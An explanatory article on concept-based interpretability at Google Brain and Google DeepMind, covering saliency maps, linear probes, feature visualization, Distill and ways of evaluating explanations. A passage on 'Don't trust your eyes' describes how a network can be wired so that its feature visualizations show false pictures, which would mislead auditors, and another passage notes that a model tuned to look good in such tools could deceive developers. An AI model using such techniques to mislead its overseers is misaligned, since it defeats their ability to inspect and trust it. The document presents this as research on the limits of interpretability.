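# Concept-based interpretability at Google Brain and its move into Google DeepMind

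## Activations, gradients and linear probes

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained machine learning model arrives at its outputs. Concept-based interpretability does this using concepts, which are properties a person can recognize in examples, such as "striped", whether or not the model ever had them as labels. Researchers at Google Brain, a deep learning team inside Google, developed much of this approach between 2015 and 2023. In April 2023, the team merged with DeepMind, Google's other large AI laboratory (Google DeepMind, 2023). The methods use a small amount of mathematics, all of which can be shown with one image classifier.

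### From pixels to class scores

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced GoogLeNet, a neural network that set a new state of the art in that year's ImageNet challenge, a competition in sorting photographs into 1,000 classes. GoogLeNet is a convenient example because Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) later tried their concept method on it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. Its input is a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers. The network passes these through 22 layers of arithmetic and outputs 1,000 numbers, one for each class, including zebra.

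Each layer consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. In GoogLeNet the function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear step like this, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum.

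The activations of a layer form a vector. One layer in the middle of GoogLeNet has a grid of 14 by 14 positions with 512 neurons at each position, so each photograph produces 100,352 activations there. These are the coordinates of a point in a space of 100,352 dimensions, and photographs that produce similar activations have points that are close together.

GoogLeNet has about 6.8 million weights, based on adding up the layer counts that Szegedy and colleagues give. Training starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts each one slightly to reduce the error on labeled photographs. The trained network classifies well, but there is no documentation of what its individual neurons do. An engineer can print all 100,352 activations for a photograph of a zebra and still not know whether the stripes affected the classification.

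The last layer of the network computes a logit for each class, which is a weighted sum of 1,024 activations. The softmax function then converts the logits to probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) points out that a class's probability can rise merely because the logits of other classes fall, so explanation methods mostly work on the logit. Suppose there were only two classes, zebra and horse, each with a logit of 2. The probability of zebra is then 50%. If the horse logit drops to 0, the probability of zebra rises to 88%, although the zebra logit has not changed.

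### The gradient with respect to the pixels

A linear model is easy to explain because its weights measure exactly how strongly the output responds to each input. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) use the example f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In GoogLeNet, no single weight connects a pixel to the zebra logit, since the influence runs through thousands of neurons. A substitute is the partial derivative of the logit with respect to a pixel value, which is the rate at which the logit changes when that value changes slightly and all the others stay fixed. If the derivative is 0.03, raising the pixel value by a small amount raises the logit by about 0.03 times that amount. The gradient is the list of all 150,528 derivatives. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call it the natural analogue, for a deep network, of a linear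 model's coefficients.

Simonyan and colleagues used the gradient to make the simplest kind of saliency map. During training, the backpropagation algorithm computes the derivatives of the error with respect to the weights. They kept the weights fixed and used the same algorithm to compute the derivatives of one logit with respect to all the pixels, which takes one backward pass through the network. For each pixel, they took the largest absolute value among the three colour derivatives, and they drew the results as a heat map over the photograph.

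They also tested whether the bright areas fall on the object. They used the saliency maps of a network trained only on image labels to draw boxes around objects for the localisation task of the 2013 ImageNet challenge. Their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winning entry, which had training data with object locations. So the gradient carries information about where the object is, but this doesn't show that the map explains the classification. Researchers studied the difference between the two for years.

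The definition of a saliency map implies two limits. First, a derivative describes the effect of small changes, so a pixel with a derivative of zero can still matter a great deal when changed by a larger amount. Second, the map assigns numbers to individual pixels, so it does not score concepts such as stripes, which span many pixels.

### Directions inside the network

To study how stripes affect the zebra logit, it helps to take the derivative with respect to the activations of a middle layer. Splitting GoogLeNet at that layer gives two functions. The lower part, f, turns an image x into a vector of activations a = f(x), and the upper part, h, turns those activations into the zebra logit, h(a). The gradient of h has one entry for each neuron in the layer, equal to the rate at which the logit changes with that neuron's activation.

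Nothing obliges us to change one neuron at a time. We can also move all the activations together, in fixed proportions, along a vector v of length 1. The rate at which the logit changes is then the directional derivative:

(h(a + εv) − h(a)) / ε, as the step ε shrinks to zero.

Where h is smooth, this equals the dot product ∇h(a) · v, which is calculated by multiplying each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of v and adding up the products.

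As an example, suppose a layer has two neurons, with activations a₁ and a₂, and the upper part of the network computes the logit h(a₁, a₂) = 2a₁ − 3·ReLU(a₂ − 1). The first neuron raises the logit, and the second has no effect until its activation passes 1, after which it lowers the logit. Suppose also that we have two photographs, A and B, and a direction given by the unit vector v = (0.6, 0.8).

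| | Photograph A | Photograph B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | (2, 0.5) | (2, 3) |
| Logit | 4 | −2 |
| Gradient | (2, 0) | (2, −3) |
| Directional derivative along v | 2 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 1.2 | 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = −1.2 |

Recomputing the logits after a small step gives the same answer. A step of 0.1 along v takes photograph A's activations to (2.06, 0.58) and raises its logit by 0.12, to 4.12. The same step from photograph B lowers the logit by 0.12. One direction can therefore raise a class score for one input and lower it for another. Photograph A also shows the first limit of gradients. The gradient's entry for the second neuron is zero, yet raising that neuron's activation from 0.5 to 3 would cut the logit from 4 to −2.

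### Linear probes

So far the direction (0.6, 0.8) has no meaning. Researchers usually find a meaningful direction by training a second, much simpler model on the activations. Alain and Bengio called such models probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), and compared them to thermometers because they measure the network at some point without altering it.

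To build a probe for stripes, researchers collect photographs with and without stripes, run them through the trained network and record one layer's activation vector, a, for each. They then fit a linear classifier, which computes w · a + b and labels a photograph "striped" when the result is positive. The fitting problem is convex, so the procedure cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. Finally, they measure the classifier's accuracy on photographs that were not used for fitting.

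The points where w · a + b equals zero form the probe's flat boundary, with most of the striped photographs on one side. The vector w is perpendicular to this boundary, so moving the activations along w is the quickest way to raise the probe's score for "striped". Scaled to length 1, w is a direction that represents the property. Kim and colleagues call a direction found this way a concept activation vector.

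Suppose that the probe for the two-neuron layer is 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂ − 2, so that (0.6, 0.8) is the "striped" direction. Photograph A scores −0.4 and photograph B scores 1.6, so the probe classifies only B as striped. But the directional derivative for B was −1.2, so moving its activations slightly in the striped direction would lower the network's "zebra" score. A probe shows that a property can be read from the activations, but the derivative is needed to determine whether the class score responds to that property, and in which direction.

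The way the network is trained explains why a flat boundary can separate its classes, though not directly why one can separate a concept like stripes. The last layer is a linear classifier, so training pushes the activations just below it into an arrangement that a linear classifier can use. Alain and Bengio found that this arrangement builds up gradually. They put probes for the 1,000 ImageNet classes at successive points of ResNet-50, another image classifier. The error was 99% on the raw pixels, 94% after the first block of layers, 77% about halfway and 31% after the last block. Deeper layers cannot add information about the photograph that their input lacked, but they can make the class easier to read off. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion and the same picture as a page of hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person can recognise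 the lion much more quickly from the picture.

The case for a linear direction is more empirical when the property, such as stripes, was never a training label. Kim and colleagues cite earlier studies in which linear combinations of neurons carried recognizable meaning, including work on the vectors that language models use for words. These findings make a linear direction a reasonable first guess, but they do not guarantee that one exists for a given concept and layer.

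Probe results can also be misleading. Alain and Bengio put probes on a small, untrained network for handwritten digits, and the error fell from 8% to 2% on the way through its random layers. A low error therefore doesn't prove that training put the property there. Probes can also overfit when there are far more activations than examples. With 100,352 activations and a few hundred photographs, a flat boundary can split the photographs into almost any two groups, even arbitrary ones. Alain and Bengio warn that results from such a probe would be meaningless, so they first reduced the number of activations, taking a random subset in one network and pooling over positions in another.

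Linear probes were first used on image classifiers and are now also used on large language models. *LPASS* (2025) describes the usual arrangement for these models, in which a probe after each layer predicts a simple characteristic, such as the number of lines in a piece of code. Researchers have used such probes to study hallucination and to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its user. Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective.

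### Kinds of explanation

Gradients and probes are post hoc methods, which explain a network that has already been trained. The alternative is to build a model that is understandable from the start. Google Research's page *Been Kim* lists an example from 2020, the concept bottleneck model. Given an X-ray, such a model first predicts concepts that doctors use, such as a bone spur, and then predicts the severity of arthritis from those concepts alone. A doctor can correct a wrong concept and see how the prediction changes. Kim and colleagues note that a built-in explanation is part of the model, but providing one is a burden for anyone who already has a network that performs well. They add that a post hoc explanation requires no retraining, but it is difficult to ensure that it matches what the network computes.

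Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one prediction, such as why a particular patient received a diagnosis, while a global explanation covers a whole class of predictions, such as why patients in general receive it. A saliency map is local, so anyone who wants a conclusion about all zebras has to look through the maps one by one. Local explanations can also conflict, as they did for photographs A and B, so a global method needs some rule for combining them.

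### The organisations before 2023

According to Google DeepMind, DeepMind started in 2010 and Google Brain in 2011. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and kept it separate from Brain until the two merged. Wattenberg and Viégas, both senior scientists at Brain, announced the People + AI Research initiative in *PAIR* (2017). The initiative drew on researchers from across Google, although Stanford HAI's *Fernanda Viégas* describes it as part of Brain. Been Kim, a research scientist at Brain, wrote the concept activation vector paper with Wattenberg, Viégas and others. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* came from Brain and the University of California, Berkeley. Sundararajan and two colleagues developed integrated gradients at Google, but they listed their affiliation only as Google Inc., so it is unclear whether they worked at Brain. Gradient saliency maps and linear probes came from outside Google,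 from Oxford and Montreal respectively. Chris Olah was a Google intern when *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) presented pictures of what image networks respond to. The post doesn't name a team. By 2018 he was at Brain, where he and Satyanarayan released the visualization library Lucid with *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018). Olah later led interpretability research at OpenAI and co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Neel Nanda worked under him at Anthropic but never worked at Brain. Nanda was about to join DeepMind's existing language model interpretability team when AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research, interviewed him in the months before the merger.

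## Feature visualization, Lucid and Distill, 2015–2021

Feature visualization produces an image that strongly activates a chosen part of a network. A program computes the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels, the same kind of gradient that a saliency map displays for a logit. It changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation, then recomputes the gradient and repeats. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues at the University of Montreal published the idea in 2009. Researchers at Google turned it into a widely used tool between 2015 and 2019, and other researchers then tested how much the pictures explain.

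### DeepDream

In June 2015, Mordvintsev and colleagues started with random noise and gradually adjusted it to raise a classifier's score for "banana". This produced recognizable bananas only after they required the image to have statistics like those of photographs, in which neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values.

The same procedure for "dumbbell" produced dumbbells with a muscular arm attached. Mordvintsev and colleagues guessed that the network may never have been trained on a photograph of a dumbbell without an arm holding it. Engineers can use such pictures to decide which training photographs to check. Unlike saliency maps, these pictures are also global explanations.

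Their better-known technique starts from a photograph and amplifies whatever a chosen layer already responds to. They described the instruction to the network as "Whatever you see there, I want more of it!" The technique maximizes the sum of the squares of the layer's activations. The most active neurons have the most influence on each step, because the derivative of a² is 2a times the derivative of a. If a cloud looks slightly like a bird, the first step makes it more birdlike, which strengthens the bird-related activations for the next step. Early layers added strokes and simple ornaments, while later ones added whole animals, because the network's training images were mostly of animals.

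Google released the code as DeepDream, and according to Olah and Satyanarayan it grew into a small art movement. DeepDream images are vague as explanations because each one mixes everything that a layer detects in a photograph.

### How to make a feature visualization

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) applied the method to individual parts of GoogLeNet. They first had to choose an objective, the quantity to maximize, which can be one neuron's activation, a channel's average activation or a class logit. In the middle layer described earlier, a channel consists of the neurons with the same index at different grid positions. These neurons share their weights, so the channel detects one pattern anywhere in the image. The researchers used channels for most of their pictures. For classes, they got better pictures from logits than from probabilities.

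The program then performs gradient ascent. It starts with an image x of random noise, keeps the network's weights fixed and repeats the update

x ← x + η∇a(x),

where a(x) is the objective and η sets the size of the step. The published pictures took 2,560 steps.

Without further constraints, the result still looks like noise. It is full of fine, high-contrast patterns that activate the neuron strongly but do not occur in photographs. The program can adjust every pixel freely, and the objective does not reward a natural appearance. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert do not claim to understand these patterns fully, but they link them to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a network misclassifies them. The architecture seems to be part of the cause. Some layers skip positions or keep only the largest value in each small region, so the backward pass gives some pixels much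 larger gradients than their neighbours, in a checkerboard pattern.

**Frequency penalties** directly suppress the fine patterns. The program can subtract a penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image slightly after each step. Both methods also weaken real edges, because edges consist of fine detail. A filter that blurs smooth areas but preserves edges reduces this problem.

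**Random transformations** favour patterns that survive small movements. Before each step, the program shifts, rotates and rescales the image by random amounts. A noise pattern that depends on exact pixel positions loses its effect when the image moves, but a recognizable shape such as an ear does not. The published pictures were made with shifts of up to 16 pixels followed by shifts of up to 8, rotations of up to 5 degrees and scale changes of up to 5%.

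**A decorrelated parameterization** changes the coordinates in which the program takes its steps. The program describes the image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine (a Fourier transform), and scales them to have equal energy. Coarse waves carry more energy in photographs, so they get a larger scale. If a coarse wave has a scale of 10 and a fine wave a scale of 1, the same step in the new coordinates changes the coarse wave ten times as much. The program also removes the correlations between the three colour values, using measurements from the training photographs.

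The new coordinates do not move the maxima of the objective, but they change the path of the ascent and so may change which maximum it reaches. The pictures looked better and developed faster. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not tell whether the method only speeds up the ascent or also acts as a constraint.

A stronger option is to train a second network to generate realistic images and search only among its outputs. This gives the most photorealistic pictures, but makes it unclear which details come from the network under study and which from the generator.

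### What the pictures showed

Google's *Feature Visualization* (2017) summarizes how the pictures for GoogLeNet progress from edges in early layers to textures, patterns and parts of objects. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argued that synthetic pictures can show what a neuron detects more precisely than photographs that activate it. Dog eyes usually appear with dog faces, so photographs alone may not reveal which of the two a neuron detects. Optimizing a picture should add only what raises the neuron's activation.

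A single picture can mislead. A picture for one channel showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers then optimized several pictures at once, with an extra term that rewarded differences between them. Some had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so the channel seemed to detect mostly fur texture. Photographs that activated the channel supported this, including one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour. Another channel responded to cats, foxes and cars, and such cases suggested that individual neurons are not always the right units to interpret. Random directions in activation space often looked meaningful too, though less often than single neurons, and the researchers said they had "almost no clue" how to select meaningful ones. Concept activation vectors avoid this problem by starting from examples that a person chooses.

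### Lucid, Building Blocks and Activation Atlas

Making these pictures involves many technical choices. Lucid, an open-source library written mainly by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, provided reusable code for the techniques. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* came with notebooks that reproduced its diagrams and that readers could adapt to other models.

In that article, Olah and Satyanarayan combined feature visualization with attribution. They paired each activation in a hidden layer with its picture, turning the list of numbers for a photograph of a Labrador into a list of icons, such as a floppy ear or a dog's snout. They estimated each neuron's contribution to a logit by multiplying its activation by its entry in the gradient. Photograph B in the earlier two-neuron example has activations (2, 3) and gradient (2, −3), so the estimated contributions are 4 and −9. These are approximations,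 since setting the second activation to zero would raise the logit by 6, not 9, because that neuron has no effect below an activation of 1.

The article also addressed the problem of having too many neurons for anyone to inspect. Olah and Satyanarayan used matrix factorization to reduce a layer's activations for one photograph to a few groups of neurons that tend to be active together. The groups are easier to read, but each photograph needs its own set.

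An activation atlas gives an overview of a network's activations across many photographs. For *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Carter, Armstrong and colleagues ran a million training photographs through GoogLeNet and recorded the activation vector at one random position in each. They arranged the vectors in two dimensions, with similar ones close together, and divided the plane into a grid. They then averaged the vectors in each cell and made a feature visualization of the average. The resulting map has regions for animal heads, water, text and food, each labelled with the class it most supports. In *Introducing activation atlases*, Olah and Schubert wrote from OpenAI and thanked three co-authors at Google.

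The atlas also led to predictions that the researchers could test. In the region that supports "great white shark", they found a picture that resembled the stitching on a baseball, apparently because the network used the same detector for red stitching and for a shark's teeth and mouth. When they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the top class changed to great white shark. They tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 photographs, and changed the class to the intended one in about two in five cases.

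This is some of the best evidence for the method, because the pictures led people to a surprising prediction about the network's behaviour that often came true. But Carter and colleagues selected the patches by hand, tested them on one network and noted that many comparisons between classes reveal no such patch. The maps also depend on the settings of the layout program, and maps of two layers are difficult to compare because similar features appear in unrelated places.

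### The journal Distill

These articles appeared in Distill, an online journal that launched on 20 March 2017. Nielsen (2017), in *Distill*, described the journal's ideal article as a single environment for explanation, code, data and interactive visualizations, where readers could work directly with models. Distill also published an interactive explanation of momentum (a technique for training networks), a series on self-organizing systems and the Circuits articles, which Olah led after leaving Google. In their 2018 review, quoted in the Open Access Tracking Project's *Distill Update 2018*, the editors reported more than a million readers and an average of 23 citations per paper.

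The community was small, and some editors were also authors. Distill (2018) acknowledged that it often needed independent acting editors to avoid conflicts of interest. Ian Goodfellow, for example, handled the review of *Feature Visualization*.

In July 2021, Distill's editors announced a one-year pause that they might extend indefinitely. Distill (2021) explained that the volunteers were burnt out, after sometimes spending 50 hours or more improving a single article. Editors had to mentor authors whose articles they might later reject. Critics also accused the journal of promoting its editors' own work, so the editors had held back some articles they thought valuable. They also no longer believed in the journal's original purpose of winning academic credit for unconventional articles. They thought open-minded institutions would value good work wherever it appeared and conservative ones would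 not change. They recommended that most authors publish on their own websites. Distill now describes the hiatus as indefinite.

### Tests with people

Until 2020, the evidence for feature visualization was mostly the pictures themselves. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) measured whether the pictures help people predict what a channel responds to. Participants studied reference images for a GoogLeNet channel, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. The reference images were either synthetic pictures made with the 2017 method or ImageNet photographs.

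Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic pictures and 92% with photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. The first experiment had only ten participants, but the gap was larger in a second experiment with 23, at 72% for synthetic pictures and 91% for photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and participants did not do significantly better on channels that looked especially interpretable than on random ones.

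Photographs may have an unfair advantage when the test images are also photographs, but Borowski and colleagues argued that people mainly want to know how a network treats natural inputs. Their test images came from the extremes of each channel's activations, which made the task easy, so 82% is closer to an upper limit than to typical performance.

In a follow-up, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested the claim that synthetic pictures reveal causes. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a square covering a different area. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. They were right 60% of the time with no reference images, 67–68% with synthetic pictures and 66–67% with photographs or other references. Always picking the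 copy in which the main object was less hidden, which requires no knowledge of the channel, would have been right 63% of the time. The synthetic pictures helped, but no more than photographs did, even on a task that should have favored them.

GoogLeNet might have been an unlucky choice, so Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, compared nine networks. They collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units (channels or neurons). Photographs were more helpful than synthetic pictures for every network, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Synthetic pictures worked significantly better for a network trained against adversarial examples than for its ordinary version, which fits the link between those examples and the noise. The comparison may slightly favour GoogLeNet, because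 earlier researchers had developed the method on it and Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted only the most important settings for each of the other networks.

### "Don't trust your eyes"

In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos and Kim, both at Google DeepMind, and Zimmermann and two others elsewhere examined whether feature visualizations reflect how a network processes photographs at all. They first built networks that produce false visualizations.

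Suppose a network has a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to donuts. Geirhos and colleagues added a small classifier E that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic picture. This is an easy distinction, because feature visualization begins with noise and its images remain unlike photographs throughout. They then wired up a new unit A, whose behaviour amounts to

A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E)),

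where k is a large constant. For a photograph, E is 1, the first term is zero and A equals F. During feature visualization, E is 0, the second term is zero and A equals D. The unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its picture shows a donut. With such circuits, the researchers scrambled the pictures for GoogLeNet's whole last layer and made units display the Mona Lisa. Scrambling the layer lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

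Their second method needs no classifier. Synthetic pictures produce much larger activations than photographs do, so the researchers added units to a ResNet-50 network that stay at zero for photographs and switch on only at extreme activations. Feature visualization then produced nearly the same picture for all 512 units in one layer, and the network's accuracy did not change. An outside auditor, such as a regulator, therefore cannot rely on these pictures if the developer has a reason to hide something.

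Most developers have no such reason, so the next experiment used an unaltered GoogLeNet. The researchers made a synthetic picture for each class and compared its activations, layer by layer, with those of photographs. They scaled the similarity so that 1 is the level between photographs of the same class and 0 is the level between photographs of different classes. The score was near 0 in the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, the activations for photographs of cats were about as different from those for a synthetic cat as from those for photographs of pizza.

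Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualization "does not explain how neural networks process natural images". Their experiment better supports a narrower conclusion, that class pictures reach a high score through different processing than photographs do. Some of the difference could come from backgrounds, since two photographs of aeroplanes often both show sky, which a synthetic picture may lack. The experiment also covered only units in the last layer, because researchers know what those should detect, whereas most work with Lucid concerned hidden layers.

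The theoretical part asks what anyone can infer from a maximum. Suppose a person knows the inputs that give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and also both values. Geirhos and colleagues proved that for neural networks in general, this knowledge cannot guarantee a better prediction for other inputs than always guessing the midpoint. A linear unit with two inputs between 0 and 1 is enough to show the problem:

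| Input | Unit 1: 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ | Unit 2: 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the minimum | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1), the maximum | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The two units have identical feature visualizations, but they respond in opposite ways to the input (1, 0). The guarantee fails even for convex functions, and it holds for linear functions only when they have a single input. This is a worst-case result, but the 82% that Borowski and colleagues measured shows that the pictures carry some information about real networks.

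### The defence and newer methods

The main defence of feature visualization predates this criticism. In 2018, Olah and Satyanarayan wrote that many of GoogLeNet's neurons have a consistent meaning, which they had checked with diverse pictures and with photographs that activated each neuron to different degrees. They accepted that neurons can be fooled, but argued that the idea of a detector is useful even if the detector is imperfect. They also warned developers that training a model to look good in an interpretability tool could produce one that misleads them. The 2017 article had said that feature visualization alone would never give a completely satisfactory understanding.

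This answers the objection to relying on a single picture, but not the finding that photographs alone help people more. The two sides recommend fairly similar practices. Geirhos and colleagues consider feature visualization useful for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis, and they recommend combining it with photographs and other methods. They add that photographs are not a complete safeguard, because other researchers have shown how to manipulate explanations based on photographs too.

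Later work has tried to make the pictures more natural. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) compares the 2017 method with MACO, a newer method that shifts the waves that make up an image but keeps their strengths the same as in a typical photograph. The comparison uses three automatic scores, including similarity to real photographs of the class, and the paper cautions that no single score is sufficient.

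Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, found that MACO and the 2017 method still give repetitive, confusing pictures on modern networks. VITAL starts with a set of reference photographs, such as those that activate a neuron most. It then adjusts the synthetic image until the activations in several layers have the same distribution as for the photographs, rather than maximizing an activation. This suppresses patterns repeated across the image, because they would produce too many high activations. For neurons inside the network, VITAL also weights each activation by its relevance to the target neuron, so that a picture of an animal's ear does not include the grass behind the animal. In a user study and on automatic measures, the pictures were easier to understand than those of earlier methods.

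The theorem about maxima does not directly apply to VITAL, because VITAL does not search for a maximum. But VITAL relies on reference photographs, so it loses some of the independence from photographs that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert considered the main advantage of optimization. If the reference photographs share a misleading background, only the relevance weights can keep it out of the visualization, and the attribution method that produces those weights may have errors.

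## How to evaluate an explanation: Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017

The user studies of feature visualization measured how well people could predict a channel's activations. Researchers could also test whether an explanation helps a doctor make fewer mistakes, or compute a score without human participants. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) classifies such tests and proposes rules for choosing among them. Finale Doshi-Velez is a machine learning researcher at Harvard University.

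At the time, researchers usually supported a claim of interpretability in one of two ways. Some showed that a system was useful in an application and inferred that it must be interpretable. Others declared a class of models, such as short lists of rules, to be interpretable and then looked for an accurate model in that class. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought both approaches relied on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". This is a reasonable first check, but it cannot establish whether a model with few input features is easier to understand than one that compares each case with a few typical examples.

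### Incomplete problems

Doshi-Velez and Kim defined interpretability as the ability to explain something to a person or present it in terms they can understand. Under this definition, a model can be interpretable to a specialist but not to a patient. They admitted that a formal definition of explanation was still elusive. The survey *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* (2026) says that researchers still lack a formal definition of interpretability, and it uses almost the same wording as the 2017 definition.

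Not every system needs an explanation. People rely on automatic mail sorting and aircraft collision avoidance without one, either because errors do little harm or because long study and use have earned their trust. Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that the need arises from incompleteness, when the formal statement of a problem leaves out something people care about. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty because engineers can calculate how uncertain an estimate of a missile's position is, but cannot do the same for a requirement that nobody has written down.

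Safety is one example, since nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail. In ethics, a bank may want a fair loan classifier, but its idea of fairness may be too abstract to encode, and it may not anticipate every bias. Objectives can also be mismatched, as when developers optimize a clinical system for cholesterol control and ignore whether patients will stick to the treatment. An explanation can help people notice the effects of these gaps, but it does not fill them.

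*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) had made a similar argument, using the example of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. The model gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. This was accurate for the patients in the data, because hospitals had treated those with asthma more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, it would have withdrawn the treatment that kept their risk low. Testing the model's accuracy on similar data would not reveal this problem, but a doctor who saw the rule about asthma could notice it.

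### Three levels of evaluation

Suppose developers have a classifier for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, and want to show doctors a heat map with each prediction. They can evaluate the heat maps at three levels.

**Application-grounded evaluation** tests explanations with experts doing the real task. For example, ophthalmologists grade photographs of the retina with and without heat maps, and researchers compare their accuracy and speed. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend also measuring how much explanations written by people would help. Application-grounded evaluation gives the most direct evidence, but it takes a lot of specialists' time, and the results may not carry over to another task.

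Researchers have done this experiment with integrated gradients, the attribution method from Google. The review *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* reports that ophthalmologists graded more accurately with predictions and heat maps than with predictions alone or no assistance. However, the assistance made them less accurate on patients without the disease. It also slowed them at first, but they became faster with experience. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* describes a later screening system that shows heat maps only for positive predictions, citing evidence that the maps improve accuracy but take up graders' time.

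**Human-grounded evaluation** uses simpler tasks, usually with lay people. Volunteers could look at a photograph and its heat map and predict the classifier's answer, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation. They could also say what would have to change for the classifier to answer differently, or choose the better of two explanations. Volunteers are cheaper and easier to find than ophthalmologists, and researchers can control conditions such as time pressure. But success on these tasks does not prove that the heat maps improve diagnosis. Borowski and colleagues' tests of feature visualization are human-grounded.

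**Functionally-grounded evaluation** uses a formal proxy for the quality of an explanation instead of experiments with people. One such proxy is the share of a heat map's brightest pixels that fall on lesions a specialist has outlined. *Systematic Comparison of Heatmapping Techniques in Deep Learning* compares heat map methods for detecting retinopathy lesions. Once the outlines exist, a computer can score thousands of heat maps with little additional work. However, a map can cover every lesion and still misrepresent what the classifier used. Randomization tests, which check whether a saliency map changes when the network's weights are replaced with random ones, also belong to this level.

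Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxies most appropriate after experiments with people have validated them. Proxies can also be suitable when a method is immature or human experiments would be unethical. Their main rule is that the evaluation should match the claim. Researchers who claim to help doctors should test their method with doctors or on a closely related task, while those who claim only to have found a sparser model can measure sparsity.

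### Connecting the levels

The simpler levels of evaluation are useful only if their results apply to real tasks, so Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted each level to inform the others. Suppose ophthalmologists have 30 seconds per photograph and struggle with heat maps that highlight many spots. Researchers could give volunteers the same time limit and vary the number of spots. If the volunteers did worse with more than five, developers could use the number of spots as a proxy and reduce it automatically. They would then test with the ophthalmologists whether the new maps helped.

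Doshi-Velez and Kim also imagined a table with a row for each real task, a column for each explanation method, and the method's performance on the task in each cell. Matrix factorization could reduce the table to a few underlying factors and predict which methods would suit a new task, much as recommendation systems predict which films a person will like. Filling the table would take a lot of work, because every cell requires an experiment in a real application.

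They therefore suggested factors that researchers could first test with simplified tasks. Preventing medical errors at the bedside and finding abusive posts on social media might require similar explanations, because both involve quick decisions about single cases, while a scientist looking for patterns in a large dataset may have days to study an explanation. Explanations also differ in their basic units, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call cognitive chunks. A chunk can be a raw input such as a pixel, a typical example or a broader category such as "neurological disorder". Concept-based methods use larger chunks than saliency maps do, so it matters how easily people can work with those chunks.

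### Recipes for aliens

Doshi-Velez, Kim and their colleagues at Harvard studied this question in human-grounded experiments. For *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), they recruited 600 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants read that a machine learning system had learned the food preferences of aliens or, in a medical version, which drugs suited the aliens' symptoms. The researchers used aliens so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew about food or medicine.

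The researchers wrote each explanation by hand as a set of if-then rules. Participants saw the rules, some facts about an alien and a recommendation, and judged whether the recommendation followed from the rules. The researchers varied the length of the explanation, the number of new concepts and how often the same conditions appeared. They also varied how they presented the concepts. In one version, a line might define "windy" as "checking the news or coughing", so that a later rule could use the word. In the other, the rule contained the whole phrase.

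Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, recruited another 900 people and added two tasks. In the simulation task, participants worked out a recommendation themselves. In the counterfactual task, they judged whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether a recommendation was correct. The table gives the estimated change in response time, in seconds, for participants who answered correctly.

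| Change to the explanation | 2018, recipes | 2018, medicine | 2019, recipes | 2019, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 | +3.3 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more term in each rule's output | +1.3 | +1.7 | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +8.4 | +4.6 | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | +2.4 | +2.1 | +0.9 | +1.9 |
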